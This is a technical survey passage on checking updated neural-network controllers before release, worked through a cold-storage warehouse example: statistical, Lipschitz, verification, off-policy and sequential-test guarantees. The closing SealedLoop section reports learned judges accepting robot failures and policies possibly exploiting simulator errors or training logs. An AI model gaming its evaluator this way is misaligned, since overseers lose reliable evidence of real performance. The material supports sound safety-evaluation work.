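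The trials also have to be independent, and the 43,200 minutes in a month of logs are not independent because one hot afternoon produces hundreds of nearly identical states. At the warehouse, a trial could be a simulated day with randomly drawn weather and starting temperature, so 688 trials would be almost two years of simulated operation. A failure rate just under 1% would still mean three or four days with a failure each year. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 69,000 simulated days without a failure.

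Each test adds to the chance that an unfit controller passes. If twelve monthly candidates each take one test at 99.9% confidence, the chance that an unfit one passes during the year is at most 1.2%. Retraining a failed candidate and testing it again raises that limit by 0.1 percentage points. Hertneck and colleagues' procedure adds trials until the bound is met and retrains the network if it never is, so strictly speaking their 99% confidence also needs correcting for repeated testing. These figures apply only to the conditions that the engineers sample, so trials based on mild summers give little evidence of how a controller will perform in a heat wave.

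### Average, sampled and worst-case limits

A student could differ from the teacher by 1 point in 9,990 states out of 10,000 and by 60 points in the other ten. Its average gap would be 1.06 points, well within the tolerance of 4. If the engineers test 688 random states, they have about an even chance of seeing none of the bad ones. The student would then pass, and correctly, because its failure rate is below 1%. Rejecting it would require a limit on the largest gap, which matters because a single minute with the valve 60 points off can shift the temperature by 0.3 degrees, more than the plant can tolerate.

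Bemporad (2026), in *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds*, compared the typical and largest gaps on a planner with four inputs. A network trained on 100,000 random samples had a mean squared error of 0.0006, or a typical gap of about 0.025, but its largest gap was 0.399, about sixteen times as big. Training to minimize the largest error over the same number of random samples barely helped, because the samples missed the inputs where the gap was largest.

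Bemporad's method trains a network, searches for the input where the network's output is furthest from the planner's, adds that input to the training data and repeats. With 1,000 initial samples and 1,000 added this way, the largest gap fell to 0.065, but training took 37 minutes instead of about one. The figure is a true upper limit only if the search finds the real maximum. The search becomes much harder as the number of input variables grows, so Bemporad recommends the method for small problems. A warehouse controller with four measurements would be small enough.

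### Building the limit into training

Engineers can also calculate a worst-case limit on the gap from the spacing of the training data if they know a Lipschitz constant for each policy, which is an upper limit on how steeply its output changes with the state. If the teacher's constant is 10 points per degree, for example, its valve openings in two states 0.1 degrees apart differ by at most 1 point.

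Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, use this to decide how much training data a network needs. They assume that the planner has a Lipschitz constant $L_\eta$, and that training can bring the gap below some $\epsilon_D$ at every training state. If the student's constant is $L_\pi$, the gap is at most $\epsilon$ everywhere as long as every state lies within

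$$\delta = \frac{\epsilon - \epsilon_D}{L_\eta + L_\pi}$$

of a training state. The proof starts from any state and moves to the nearest training state. Over that distance, the teacher's action changes by at most $L_\eta\delta$ and the student's by at most $L_\pi\delta$, and at the training state the two differ by at most $\epsilon_D$. These three amounts add up to $\epsilon$. If the planner can also withstand an error of $\epsilon$, the network inherits its stability and keeps the plant within its limits, with no need for a test afterwards.

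Suppose the warehouse teacher's constant is 10 points per degree, the student's is 12, the training error is 1.8 points and the tolerance is 4 points. Then $\delta = (4 - 1.8)/(10 + 12) = 0.1$ degrees, and 50 training states cover a 10-degree range of air temperature. With four measurements of the same kind, the engineers need $50^4$ states, or about 6 million. Luo and colleagues' cooling plants had 50 sensor readings, which would require about $10^{85}$ states.

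The formula is easier to satisfy when the student is both accurate and smooth. Alsmeier and colleagues therefore trained one network to match the planner's slope as well as its action, and penalised large weights. On a simulated pendulum, this cut the network's Lipschitz constant from 384 to 208 and the largest training error from 3.23 to 1.82. The network still broke the limits on the pendulum's motion in 40% of time steps, compared with 47% for an ordinary network. The theorem did not apply to this experiment, because the planner had no built-in tolerance and the 350 training states were too far apart, at roughly 0.27. For a tolerance of 2.5, the formula would have required a training state within about 0.003 of every state, even if the planner's action never changed.

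*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, a follow-up by Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), meets far more of the conditions. They simulated a reactor with four state variables and designed the planner to withstand an error of 0.05, a tenth of the action's range. They kept the network's Lipschitz constant below 3.5 during training and estimated the planner's at 3.15. The formula then gave a spacing of 0.006, which required 6,417,883 training states. Over 100 test runs, the largest gap was 0.00086 and no run broke a limit.

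That gap is 58 times smaller than the tolerance, so the method required much more data than this network seems to have needed. The certificate could also be wrong, because the planner's Lipschitz constant is only an estimate from 10,000 states. If the planner's action changes faster than estimated somewhere between those states, the spacing would be invalid. The action can also change abruptly where a different limit starts to constrain the plan. The theorem requires the nearest training state to lie on the same side of any such boundary, and spacing the training states evenly does not ensure this.

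A generous tolerance also restricts the planner. In a second example, the planner for a simulated drone had to withstand errors of 3 newtons in a thrust range of 60. By the end of a 30-step plan, allowing for these errors removed 31% of the permitted range of heights and 37% of the range of speeds. A warehouse planner that left so much room for copying errors might have to keep the air colder than necessary and waste energy.

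### Proving a property of a network

Verification software can sometimes establish a worst-case limit without relying on the spacing of samples. It takes a region of inputs, such as every state with the air above 6 degrees, and calculates a range that is certain to contain all of the network's outputs. If that range lies above 70%, the network always opens the valve more than 70% in those states.

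The network's units make the calculation difficult. A common type, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. When a region includes both cases, the software uses an approximation that makes the range too wide. If the result is inconclusive, the software splits the problem into two cases, with the unit on and with it off, and keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with each unit.

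Another difficulty is that analysing the teacher and student separately can overstate the gap between them. If both choose openings between 40% and 60% over some region, this analysis can show only that they differ by at most 20 percentage points, even if they are identical. *ReluDiff* (2020) reports that one leading tool failed to prove two identical networks equal after several hours, and that another could not do it however long it ran.

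Differential verification avoids this by carrying a limit on the difference itself through the layers. If $x$ and $x'$ are the signals entering the same layer of two networks with weights $W$ and $W'$, then

$$Wx - W'x' = W(x - x') + (W - W')x'$$

Both terms are small when the incoming signals and the weights are similar. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, built a tool on this principle that was typically more than ten times faster than competing tools in eight of nine comparisons. They list student-teacher training among the uses of such proofs. However, the method needs two networks with the same number of layers and works best when their weights are similar, and a small student rarely resembles a large teacher in either respect. Deciding whether two ReLU networks ever differ by more than a given amount is also coNP-complete, so all known methods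 take exponential time in the worst case.

Another approach encodes both networks as a single optimisation problem and can compare networks with different structures. The example in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) has only 84 ReLU units across both networks. For the warehouse, differential verification is therefore better suited to comparing the candidate with the deployed student, provided the two have the same structure and the candidate's training started from the deployed weights.

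### Reusing a proof after an update

If engineers have already proved a property of the deployed student, the same similarity can make it faster to prove that property for the updated one. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes software that keeps the cases into which it split the old problem, but drops splits that contributed little. The remaining cases still cover every input whatever the weights are, so the software can start from them and check each one for the new network. In the best example, this cut the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7.

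The researchers tested the method on networks of 300 to 9,508 units, which is large enough for many controllers. The updates rounded the weights to save memory, and the average speed-ups were 3.8-fold for aircraft collision-avoidance networks and 2.4-fold for image classifiers. The gain shrank when the researchers changed every weight at random. With changes of 2%, speed-ups on five classifiers were 1.3-fold to 2.0-fold, but with changes of 10%, four of the five took longer to verify than they would have from scratch. A student trained from new random weights each month would gain nothing from the old proof.

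*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) proposes proving a property for a whole interval of weights. The proof remains valid after any update that keeps the weights inside the interval. A wider interval covers larger updates but also widens the calculated range of outputs, and at some point the proof fails.

### Why closeness to a reinforcement-learning teacher does not show safety

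The guarantees for copied planners hold because engineers designed the planner to withstand errors. *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) notes that small copying errors alone do not generally guarantee that a controller is stable or satisfies its constraints. A teacher retrained by reinforcement learning usually has no proof of either property, so a tight limit on the gap shows only that the student behaves like a teacher whose safety is unknown, and the student may share its faults.

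The warehouse's tolerance of 4 points assumed that the teacher never lets the air pass 4.8 degrees and that deviations under its control shrink by 10% a minute. If deviations grow instead, as in the earlier example with $r = 1.1$, a student can meet the tolerance and still drift far from the teacher's run. Retraining can change both properties, so the engineers would have to establish them again every month.

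Some methods prove that the reinforcement-learning policy is stable as part of training. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, alternate between training the network to earn more reward and checking whether it would remain stable if the plant responded somewhat more strongly or later than the model predicts. If they cannot prove this, they move the network's parameters to a nearby set for which they can. They demonstrated the method in simulation on a flexible rod mounted on a cart. The method needs a largely linear model of the plant with known limits on its errors. The proof applies only to the trained network, so a student distilled from it would need its own proof.

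Talukder and Kumar (2021), in *Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability*, instead calculate how steep a network may be. They combine a simple linear controller with a network that adjusts its action, and find a Lipschitz limit within which any such network keeps the plant stable from a set of safe starting states. They then use reinforcement learning to search for the best network within that limit. Because the guarantee covers every network within the limit, engineers could apply it directly to a student with the same form, and the student's safety would no longer depend on the teacher. But the method also requires a trustworthy model of the plant, including limits on how its properties may vary, and the published test is a single simulated example.

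Without such a proof, the warehouse's engineers can test the teacher's tolerance in a simulator. They could shift its valve openings by up to 4 points and count the days on which the air exceeds 5.0 degrees. The test should include shifts that stay in one direction for hours, because a student may open the valve too little all afternoon. Random shifts alone would be too lenient because they partly cancel out. The test would still sample only some of the errors a student could make, and its reliability depends on how well the simulator matches the plant.

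## Guarantees of improvement from logged data

A student can copy its teacher closely and still perform worse than the policy it replaces, so a release check can test the student's performance instead of its similarity to the teacher. Before running the student, engineers use the deployed policy's logs to calculate a lower bound on the total reward the student will earn. They release the student only if this bound exceeds what the deployed policy earns. This method needs no simulator, but the bound is often too low to show any improvement.

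### The performance difference lemma

Let $R(\pi)$ be the expected discounted total reward of the deployed policy $\pi$, and let $\pi'$ be a new policy. An action's advantage, $A_\pi(s,a)$, is here the gain from taking it once and then returning to the deployed policy. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, prove that

$$R(\pi') - R(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi'},\, a\sim\pi'}\left[A_\pi(s,a)\right]$$

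We can see why by forecasting, at the start of a run, the reward the deployed policy would earn. After each step of $\pi'$, we replace the old state's value in the forecast with the reward just received plus the discounted value of the new state. On average, this changes the forecast by the advantage of the action taken, discounted to the start of the run. By the end of the run, the forecast equals the reward that $\pi'$ earned, so the discounted advantages add up, on average, to the difference in reward between the policies. If the warehouse's candidate has an average advantage of 0.02 points a minute and $\gamma = 0.99$ per minute, its total discounted reward is 2 points higher.

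The formula is exact, but it averages over the new policy's state distribution, $d_{\pi'}$, while the logged states come from $d_\pi$. A candidate policy may choose better openings in every logged state and then reach warmer or colder states where it chooses badly.

### How far a policy can move

Kakade and Langford first limit this problem for a mixture, which follows $\pi'$ in a random share $\alpha$ of its decisions and the deployed policy in the rest. They show that

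$$R(\pi_{\text{mix}}) - R(\pi) \ge \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A} - \frac{2\alpha\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

where $\mathbb{A}$ is the average advantage of $\pi'$ in the deployed policy's states and $\varepsilon$ is the size of its largest average advantage or disadvantage in any one state. Until the mixture first follows $\pi'$, it visits the same states as the deployed policy. After that, the estimate of its advantage can be wrong by up to $2\varepsilon$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\mathbb{A} = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the formula guarantees an improvement only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.0005. The new policy could then set the warehouse's valve less than once a day.

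Their algorithm estimates $\mathbb{A}$ from samples and stops if the estimate is too small. Otherwise, it makes an update small enough to guarantee improvement with high probability. But it needs to restart the plant in states the engineers choose, which usually requires a simulator.

A mixture also needs both networks on the controller. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extend the limit to any new policy:

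$$R(\pi') \ge L_\pi(\pi') - \frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

Here $L_\pi(\pi')$ is the estimate of the new policy's reward based on the deployed policy's states, $\varepsilon$ is now the largest absolute advantage of any action, and $\alpha$ is the largest total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the penalty is $39{,}600\,\alpha^2$. It stays below 1 only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.005, so in each state the engineers can move only about half a percentage point of probability from some valve openings to others.

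Such a small change can't improve the return much. Moving a share $\alpha$ of the probability raises $L_\pi$ by at most $2\alpha\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Subtracting the penalty and choosing the best $\alpha$ leaves at most $\varepsilon/(4\gamma)$, so in this example the theorem can't guarantee an improvement of more than about 0.25 points per update. The theorem is useless for a student that outputs one exact opening, because even a change from 50.0% to 50.1% moves all the probability to a different action, which makes $\alpha = 1$ and the penalty 39,600 points.

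Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical penalty would make updates very small. Their algorithm, TRPO, instead limits the average KL divergence between the old and new policies, which permits larger steps but gives up the guarantee of improvement. It learned simulated swimming, hopping and walking, and its policies tended to improve steadily. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) calculates how much reward such a step could lose:

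$$R(\pi') - R(\pi) \ge -\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the limit on the divergence and $\varepsilon$ is again the largest average advantage or disadvantage in any state. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the possible loss is 1,400 points. The performance difference lemma alone already limits it to 100, so at this setting the formula adds nothing.

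These limits have been more useful as reasons to keep training steps small. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) still uses the theorem to justify small steps when training language models. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) describes variants of standard algorithms that consistently kept a lower-bound guarantee, but the tasks were classical control problems, which are much simpler than most plants.

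### Reweighting the logged runs

One method of off-policy evaluation is importance weighting, which counts a logged run more heavily if the candidate would have been more likely to produce it. For a run of $T$ steps with total reward $G$, the weighted reward is

$$X = G\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi'(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The plant's probabilities cancel because both policies control the same plant, so the method needs no model of it. If the deployed policy has some chance of taking every action the candidate might take, the average of $X$ over many runs approaches the candidate's true reward.

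Over long runs, the multiplication makes the estimate depend heavily on a few unusual runs. Suppose the deployed policy opens the valve to 60% in 10% of minutes and to 50% otherwise, while the candidate chooses 60% in 16.7% of minutes. Over 100 minutes, a typical run with ten openings to 60% has a weight of 0.16, and a rare run with twenty has a weight of 58, although the average weight is 1.

The second moment, the average of the squared weight, measures this effect. For one step it is

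$$0.9\left(\frac{0.833}{0.9}\right)^2 + 0.1\left(\frac{0.167}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 1.05$$

and for 100 steps it is $1.05^{100}$, or about 131. As a rule of thumb, dividing the number of runs by the second moment gives the number of ordinary runs that would be equally informative. A month at the warehouse contains 432 runs of 100 minutes, which would be worth about three. For full days of 1,440 minutes, the second moment is about $3 \times 10^{30}$.

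Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, turned these estimates into a test. They scale the total rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and cap each weighted reward at a value $c$, so that $Y_i = \min(X_i, c)$. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower limit on the capped average is also a lower limit on the candidate's reward. With one cap for all $n$ runs, the limit is

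$$\bar{Y} - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} - \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{v}\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

with confidence $1-\delta$, where $\bar{Y}$ and $\hat{v}$ are the mean and sample variance of the capped values. A low cap discards real reward and a high one widens the margin, so they use a twentieth of the data to choose $c$ and the rest to calculate the limit.

They tested this on 100,000 runs of a simplified mountain-car problem, in which a simulated car must climb a hill. Each run had only 20 steps. The average weighted reward was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, although the theoretical maximum was $10^{9.4}$, about 2.5 billion.

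| Method | 95% lower limit on the candidate's reward |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein inequality | −129,703 |
| Anderson's inequality | 0.055 |
| Thomas and colleagues' capped limit | 0.154 |

The first two methods account for the largest possible value, even though it never occurred. Their limits are below 0, which makes them useless because no reward can be that low. The capped limit would justify releasing the candidate if the deployed policy scored 0.15, but not if it scored 0.16.

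The warehouse would need far more data. If total rewards are close to 0.8 and the second moment is 131, the weighted rewards have a variance of about 83. Without a cap, reducing just the last term of the formula to 0.02 would take about 1.5 million runs of 100 minutes, or 290 years of operation. A cap would reduce the variance but also lower the estimate.

If the deployed policy always outputs one opening and the candidate chooses any other, every run has a weight of zero and the lower limit can't rise above zero. To avoid this, the engineers would have to add some randomness to the deployed policy and log the probability of each action. They should also keep the logs for this test out of training, because a candidate may have learned to exploit chance patterns in its training logs.

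Other estimators reduce the variance but introduce bias or rely on additional assumptions. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes dividing the weighted total by the sum of the weights, which adds some bias but can greatly reduce the variance. If one run has nearly all the weight, however, the estimate is still close to that run's reward. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019) replaces the long product with estimates of how often the candidate would visit each state at each step. Its error bound no longer grows exponentially with the length of the run, but the proof requires a finite set of states. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) obtains approximate limits by repeatedly resampling the logs and fitting a model of the plant to each sample, but these limits can be wrong if the model is inaccurate.

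### Following the old policy where data are scarce

Engineers can restrict a candidate in advance to changes that the logs support, instead of testing it after training. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents one such method, SPIBB, which counts how often each action occurs in each state. If the count is below a threshold $N$, the new policy must keep the deployed policy's probability for that action. It can give the remaining probability to whichever action that meets the threshold has the highest estimated value.

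The table shows a hot afternoon at the warehouse with a threshold of 20.

| Valve opening | Records | Deployed policy | SPIBB policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 20% | 0% |
| 50% | 275 | 55% | 0% |
| 60% | 120 | 24% | 99% |
| 90% | 5 | 1% | 1% |

Even if the critic greatly overestimates the value of the 90% opening, the new policy uses it no more often than before. Implicit Q-learning would avoid an opening with no records, but could still learn from five records with lucky outcomes.

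With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true improvement satisfies

$$R(\pi')-R(\pi) \ge \hat{R}(\pi')-\hat{R}(\pi) - \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}}$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the reward predicted by a model fitted to the logs, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The last term is the allowance for errors in the model. Suppose the warehouse has only 100 states and ten valve openings, with rewards between −1 and 1, so that $V_{\max} = 100$. To reduce the allowance to 5 points with 95% confidence, $N$ must be about 10 billion. Collecting that many records for one action in one state would take more than 19,000 years.

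Laroche and colleagues' experiments used much lower thresholds, typically 5 to 20. In one, an agent crossed a grid of 25 squares and sometimes slipped in the wrong direction. The researchers generated 100,000 datasets and examined the worst 1% of the resulting policies. Ordinary offline learning improved average performance but often produced very bad policies, even from large datasets, because some actions appeared only once or twice in the data. SPIBB almost never performed worse than the deployed policy, except slightly with low thresholds and only ten recorded runs. A gate based on importance weighting was also nearly safe, but performed best with its confidence level set to just 10%.

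SPIBB was most useful when the starting policy was already good. On randomly generated problems with a poor starting policy, ordinary learning outperformed SPIBB because SPIBB was too cautious with small datasets. With a very good starting policy, only the SPIBB methods still performed well in the worst 1% of cases.

A neural-network version of SPIBB, also tested on a simulated helicopter, replaced exact counts with a measure of how many similar states the data contained. Ordinary deep Q-learning produced policies that were worse on average than the starting policy. With thresholds of 8 or more, the SPIBB version improved both the average and the worst 10% of results. The theorem does not cover these approximate counts, so the results are evidence for the rule rather than for the guarantee.

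A hard threshold treats an action with 19 records very differently from one with 20. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) instead lets the policy change more where the model is less uncertain. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) extends the guarantee to logs from an unknown policy by estimating that policy from the data. That could help when some of the warehouse's records come from staff who set the valve by hand.

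### Deep SPI and errors in a learned model

Counting is impractical when every state is a different combination of sensor readings. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, use a world model instead, a network that predicts the reward and the next state. An encoder first condenses each observation into a simpler internal state. Their theorem needs the model to be accurate only on average over the deployed policy's own states and actions:

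$$R(\pi')-R(\pi) \ge \hat{R}(\pi')-\hat{R}(\pi)-\zeta$$

$$\zeta = E\left(\frac{L_R}{\gamma}+K_V L_P\right)\left(\frac{1}{1/D-\gamma}+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

$L_R$ is the average error in the predicted reward, and $L_P$ is the average error in the predicted next state. $K_V$ is an upper bound on how steeply value changes between nearby states in the model, and $E$ is the average length of a run. $D$ is the largest factor by which the new policy raises the probability of any action.

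The theorem requires $D$ to be below $1/\gamma$, or about 1.01 when $\gamma = 0.99$. If the warehouse's deployed policy uses an opening 10% of the time, that share could therefore rise to at most 10.1% after one update and 11.3% after twelve. An action that the deployed policy never takes must keep a probability of zero. The model must also respond smoothly to changes in state, the encoder must stay fixed during the update, and the plant must eventually reset. Engineers can relax the last condition if they know the plant's long-run distribution of states.

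Even under these conditions, small model errors matter. Suppose each day at the warehouse is a run of 1,440 steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 and $D = 1.005$. If the model predicts the next state perfectly but its reward predictions are wrong by 0.001 on average, $\zeta$ is about 435 points. The total discounted reward can't exceed 100, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Reducing $\zeta$ to 1 would require an average reward error of about two millionths of a point.

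Delgrange and colleagues turn the theory into a training algorithm, DeepSPI, by adding the model's errors to the objective of PPO, a successor to TRPO. The algorithm removes the incentive to change action probabilities too far but does not strictly prevent it. On randomised versions of 57 Atari games, it performed better overall than both PPO and a version of PPO with the same model losses but no restriction on how those losses changed the policy. The policy learned by playing the games, not from a fixed log. When the researchers instead trained it on runs generated by the world model, which is closer to retraining a teacher in a learned simulator, its median score was below those of the other methods.

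In a small maze experiment, two squares had the same value under the initial policy, but a different action earned a bonus in one and a heavy penalty in the other. PPO's network learned to treat the squares as identical, so its best policy avoided that action in both and earned about 4.8. DeepSPI's network kept them apart and earned about 8. A warehouse student with little capacity may similarly merge two situations that the old policy handled alike, then fail to copy a teacher that has learned to handle them differently.

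### What distillation takes away

If the engineers apply one of these methods to the teacher $\eta$, the guarantee covers the teacher, which never runs the valve. The student $\hat{\pi}$ may perform worse, and applying the performance difference lemma to the two networks limits how much:

$$R(\hat{\pi})-R(\pi) \ge G_\eta-\frac{2\epsilon A_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

$G_\eta$ is the teacher's guaranteed gain over the deployed policy, $\epsilon$ is the average total variation distance between student and teacher in the student's states, and $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value of the teacher's advantage. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $A_{\max} = 1$, copying error can lower the student's return by up to $200\epsilon$ points. Even the largest gain that Schulman and colleagues' theorem could guarantee for one update, about 0.25 points, would no longer be guaranteed at $\epsilon = 0.00125$.

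For networks that output one exact opening, the engineers instead need to limit the difference between the student's and teacher's openings. Suppose the student loses at most 0.001 points for each percentage point of difference if the teacher takes over a minute later. A student that stays within 2 percentage points of the teacher then loses at most $0.002/(1-0.99) = 0.2$ points in total. If the teacher's guaranteed gain is 0.15 points, the student could be 0.05 points worse than the deployed policy, so the gate should reject it.

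Copying errors can also break the conditions of a guarantee. If the teacher leaves a rare action's probability at 5% but the student raises it to 5.1%, the increase is a factor of 1.02, which is more than Deep SPI allows at $\gamma = 0.99$. A student distilled from new random weights also has a new encoder. SPIBB's rule is easier to restore. If the controller has room for the extra data, the engineers can check the student's probabilities against the counts and correct them.

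Language-model training has a similar gap between the policy that learns and the policy that acts, because different software can compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters. *EPRO* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee in which error in predicting the acting policy reduces both the size of a justified update and its guaranteed benefit. In the formula, an error half as large as the estimated gradient (the direction and strength of improvement) leaves a quarter of the guaranteed benefit, and an error as large as the gradient leaves none.

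Engineers can apply importance weighting directly to the student, so they don't need the subtraction. The method requires only the student's action probabilities, regardless of how the student was trained.

### Which limits can decide an update

Of these methods, the capped importance-weighting limit is the most credible basis for a decision, provided that runs are short, logged actions vary and there are many thousands of runs. A controller that makes 20 decisions per batch of product might meet these conditions, but the warehouse's valve makes 1,440 decisions a day, so its runs are too long. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the trust-region and Deep SPI limits are too loose to base a decision on, except for tiny policy changes or almost perfect models, and are better used to guide training. SPIBB's formal limit is also too loose, but its rule is a sensible restriction on a teacher that learns from logs.

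Even a tight limit would cover only the expected reward, and only while the plant behaves as it did in the logs. A candidate could get a higher average reward by saving energy every day, yet let the food spoil once a year. The engineers would need a separate limit on how often the air gets too warm, and the logs contain few such failures to estimate it from.

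## Testing a candidate against the deployed policy

Limits calculated from logs are usually too loose to decide whether to deploy an update. A more direct check is to run the candidate and the deployed policy under the same new conditions and compare the results. This can reject a student that has copied a harmful fault, which a test of copying accuracy cannot do.

### Comparing both policies on the same days

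At the warehouse, the weather affects the daily score more than the choice of policy does. If each policy ran on its own random sample of simulated days, a mild week could make the worse one look better. Engineers can avoid this by giving both policies the same weather, deliveries and starting temperatures, and looking only at the difference between their scores on each day. If the daily scores of both policies have standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of that difference is

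$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

Suppose $\sigma$ is 10 points and the candidate is truly 1 point better. With separate days, $\rho = 0$ and the variance is 200. An ordinary test at the 5% level needs about 1,570 days per policy to detect the gain four times out of five. With shared days and $\rho = 0.95$, the variance is 10, and about 78 days are enough.

The real plant can't follow two policies on the same day. Engineers could choose one at random each day, but goods chilled on one day would still be colder the next. A simulator avoids this problem, but if the teacher trained in the same simulator, the candidate may have learned to exploit the simulator's errors.

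### Why repeated checks break an ordinary test

An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, but only if the engineers choose the number of trials in advance and read the result once. If they check at five equally spaced points and stop at the first significant result, the error rate is about 14%. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) notes that it approaches 100% if they keep checking indefinitely. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that adding trials to an inconclusive robot test and repeating the analysis also invalidates the result.

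A sequential test lets engineers check after every trial. One type works like a series of bets. The tester starts with a capital of 1 and each time stakes a share $\xi_n$ of it on the candidate doing better. If the difference in score on trial $n$ is $d_n$, between −1 and 1, the capital becomes

$$X_n = X_{n-1}(1+\xi_n d_n)$$

The tester accepts the candidate and stops when the capital reaches 20. If the candidate is no better, $d_n$ averages zero or less, so the average capital cannot rise above its starting value of 1. But if more than 5% of tests of such candidates ended in acceptance, the average capital would exceed $0.05 \times 20 = 1$. The chance of a wrong acceptance is therefore at most 5%, however often the tester checks the capital.

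For example, suppose a policy passes a simulated day if it meets an energy target and keeps the air cold enough. On 15% of days only the candidate passes, on 5% only the deployed policy passes, and on the rest both pass or both fail. A tester who always stakes half the capital multiplies it by 1.5 when only the candidate passes and by 0.5 when only the deployed policy does. The capital typically reaches 20 after about 115 days.

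On a real towel-folding task, Snyder and colleagues compared policies with success rates of 56% and 92%. Sequential tests needed 17 to 23 trials of each policy, fewer than the 50 the researchers had run. On a task with rates of 68% and 76%, even 100 trials of each were inconclusive. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) used partial credit and other progress scores in a betting test that needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard fixed-size tests.

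### SealedLoop: a judge hidden from training

*Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan et al., 2026) applies a sequential test to policies that learn from their own experience. The paper uses "judge" for whatever scores a policy, such as a person, a program or a learned model. In most training loops for such policies, the judge that selects the training data also decides whether the new policy is better. The paper's framework, SealedLoop, adds a sealed judge, whose data, parameters and schedule are hidden from the training process.

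Each round has four steps:

1. Engineers fix the test conditions and the rule for drawing them.
2. The training process produces a candidate using only its own judge.
3. The candidate and the current policy run on the same sealed conditions until the test reaches a decision or its budget runs out.
4. The training process learns only whether the candidate passed.

After each pair of runs, the test calculates a range for the candidate's true gain over the deployed policy. It bets against every possible value of the gain and rules out a value once the capital from betting against it reaches 20. The candidate passes if the whole range is above zero and fails if the whole range is below. If the budget runs out before either happens, the deployed policy stays in place.

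The chance of a wrong decision is at most 5% if each new difference equals the true gain on average, whatever the earlier results were. Random draws meet this condition if they are independent of each other and of the candidate. If training used the test days, the candidate could fit them and pass because of a gain that exists only on those days. The manipulation experiments did not use fully independent draws, so the researchers also measured the error rate in simulation. At worst, 1.2% of candidates without a real gain passed.

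Running both judges on every candidate shows why a reported gain is false:

$$\text{reported} - \text{sealed} = \underbrace{(\text{reported} - \text{true on the loop's data})}_{\text{judge error}} + \underbrace{(\text{true on the loop's data} - \text{sealed})}_{\text{transfer gap}}$$

Suppose the warehouse's critic estimates a 6% energy saving on logged days, the true saving on those days is 4%, and energy use on fresh days rises by 1%. The total gap is 7 percentage points, of which 2 are judge error and 5 are the transfer gap. A better critic could remove the 2 points, but detecting the other 5 requires data from outside the logged days.

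### Results in simulation

The manipulation experiments used three simulated tasks in which a robot put a grocery item into a basket. A classifier labelled each attempt, and a VLA trained on the attempts labelled successful. The sealed judge was the simulator's success check, applied to unseen starting conditions. In one round, the classifier accepted 65 of the candidate's 196 failures. In the failures the researchers show, the gripper was still holding the item at the edge of the basket, which looked like success on camera. In another round, the classifier accepted all 36 of the next candidate's failures, having just retrained on attempts that contained no failures.

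In the driving experiments, a learned critic picked the best of 20 proposed paths for each camera frame, and the policy then trained on those choices. The training data came from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The sealed judge used 16,685 frames from Boston and a rule-based score from 0 to 1. The table covers the first five rounds of each run.

| Experiment | Judge that decided | Candidates | Kept | Worse policies kept | Confirmed gains rejected |
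|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Sealed judge | 45 | 12 | – | – |
| Manipulation | Classifier | 45 | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Manipulation | True success on the loop's own tests | 45 | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| Driving | Sealed judge | 15 | 0 | – | – |
| Driving | Critic | 30 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

(The last two columns use the sealed judge as the reference.)

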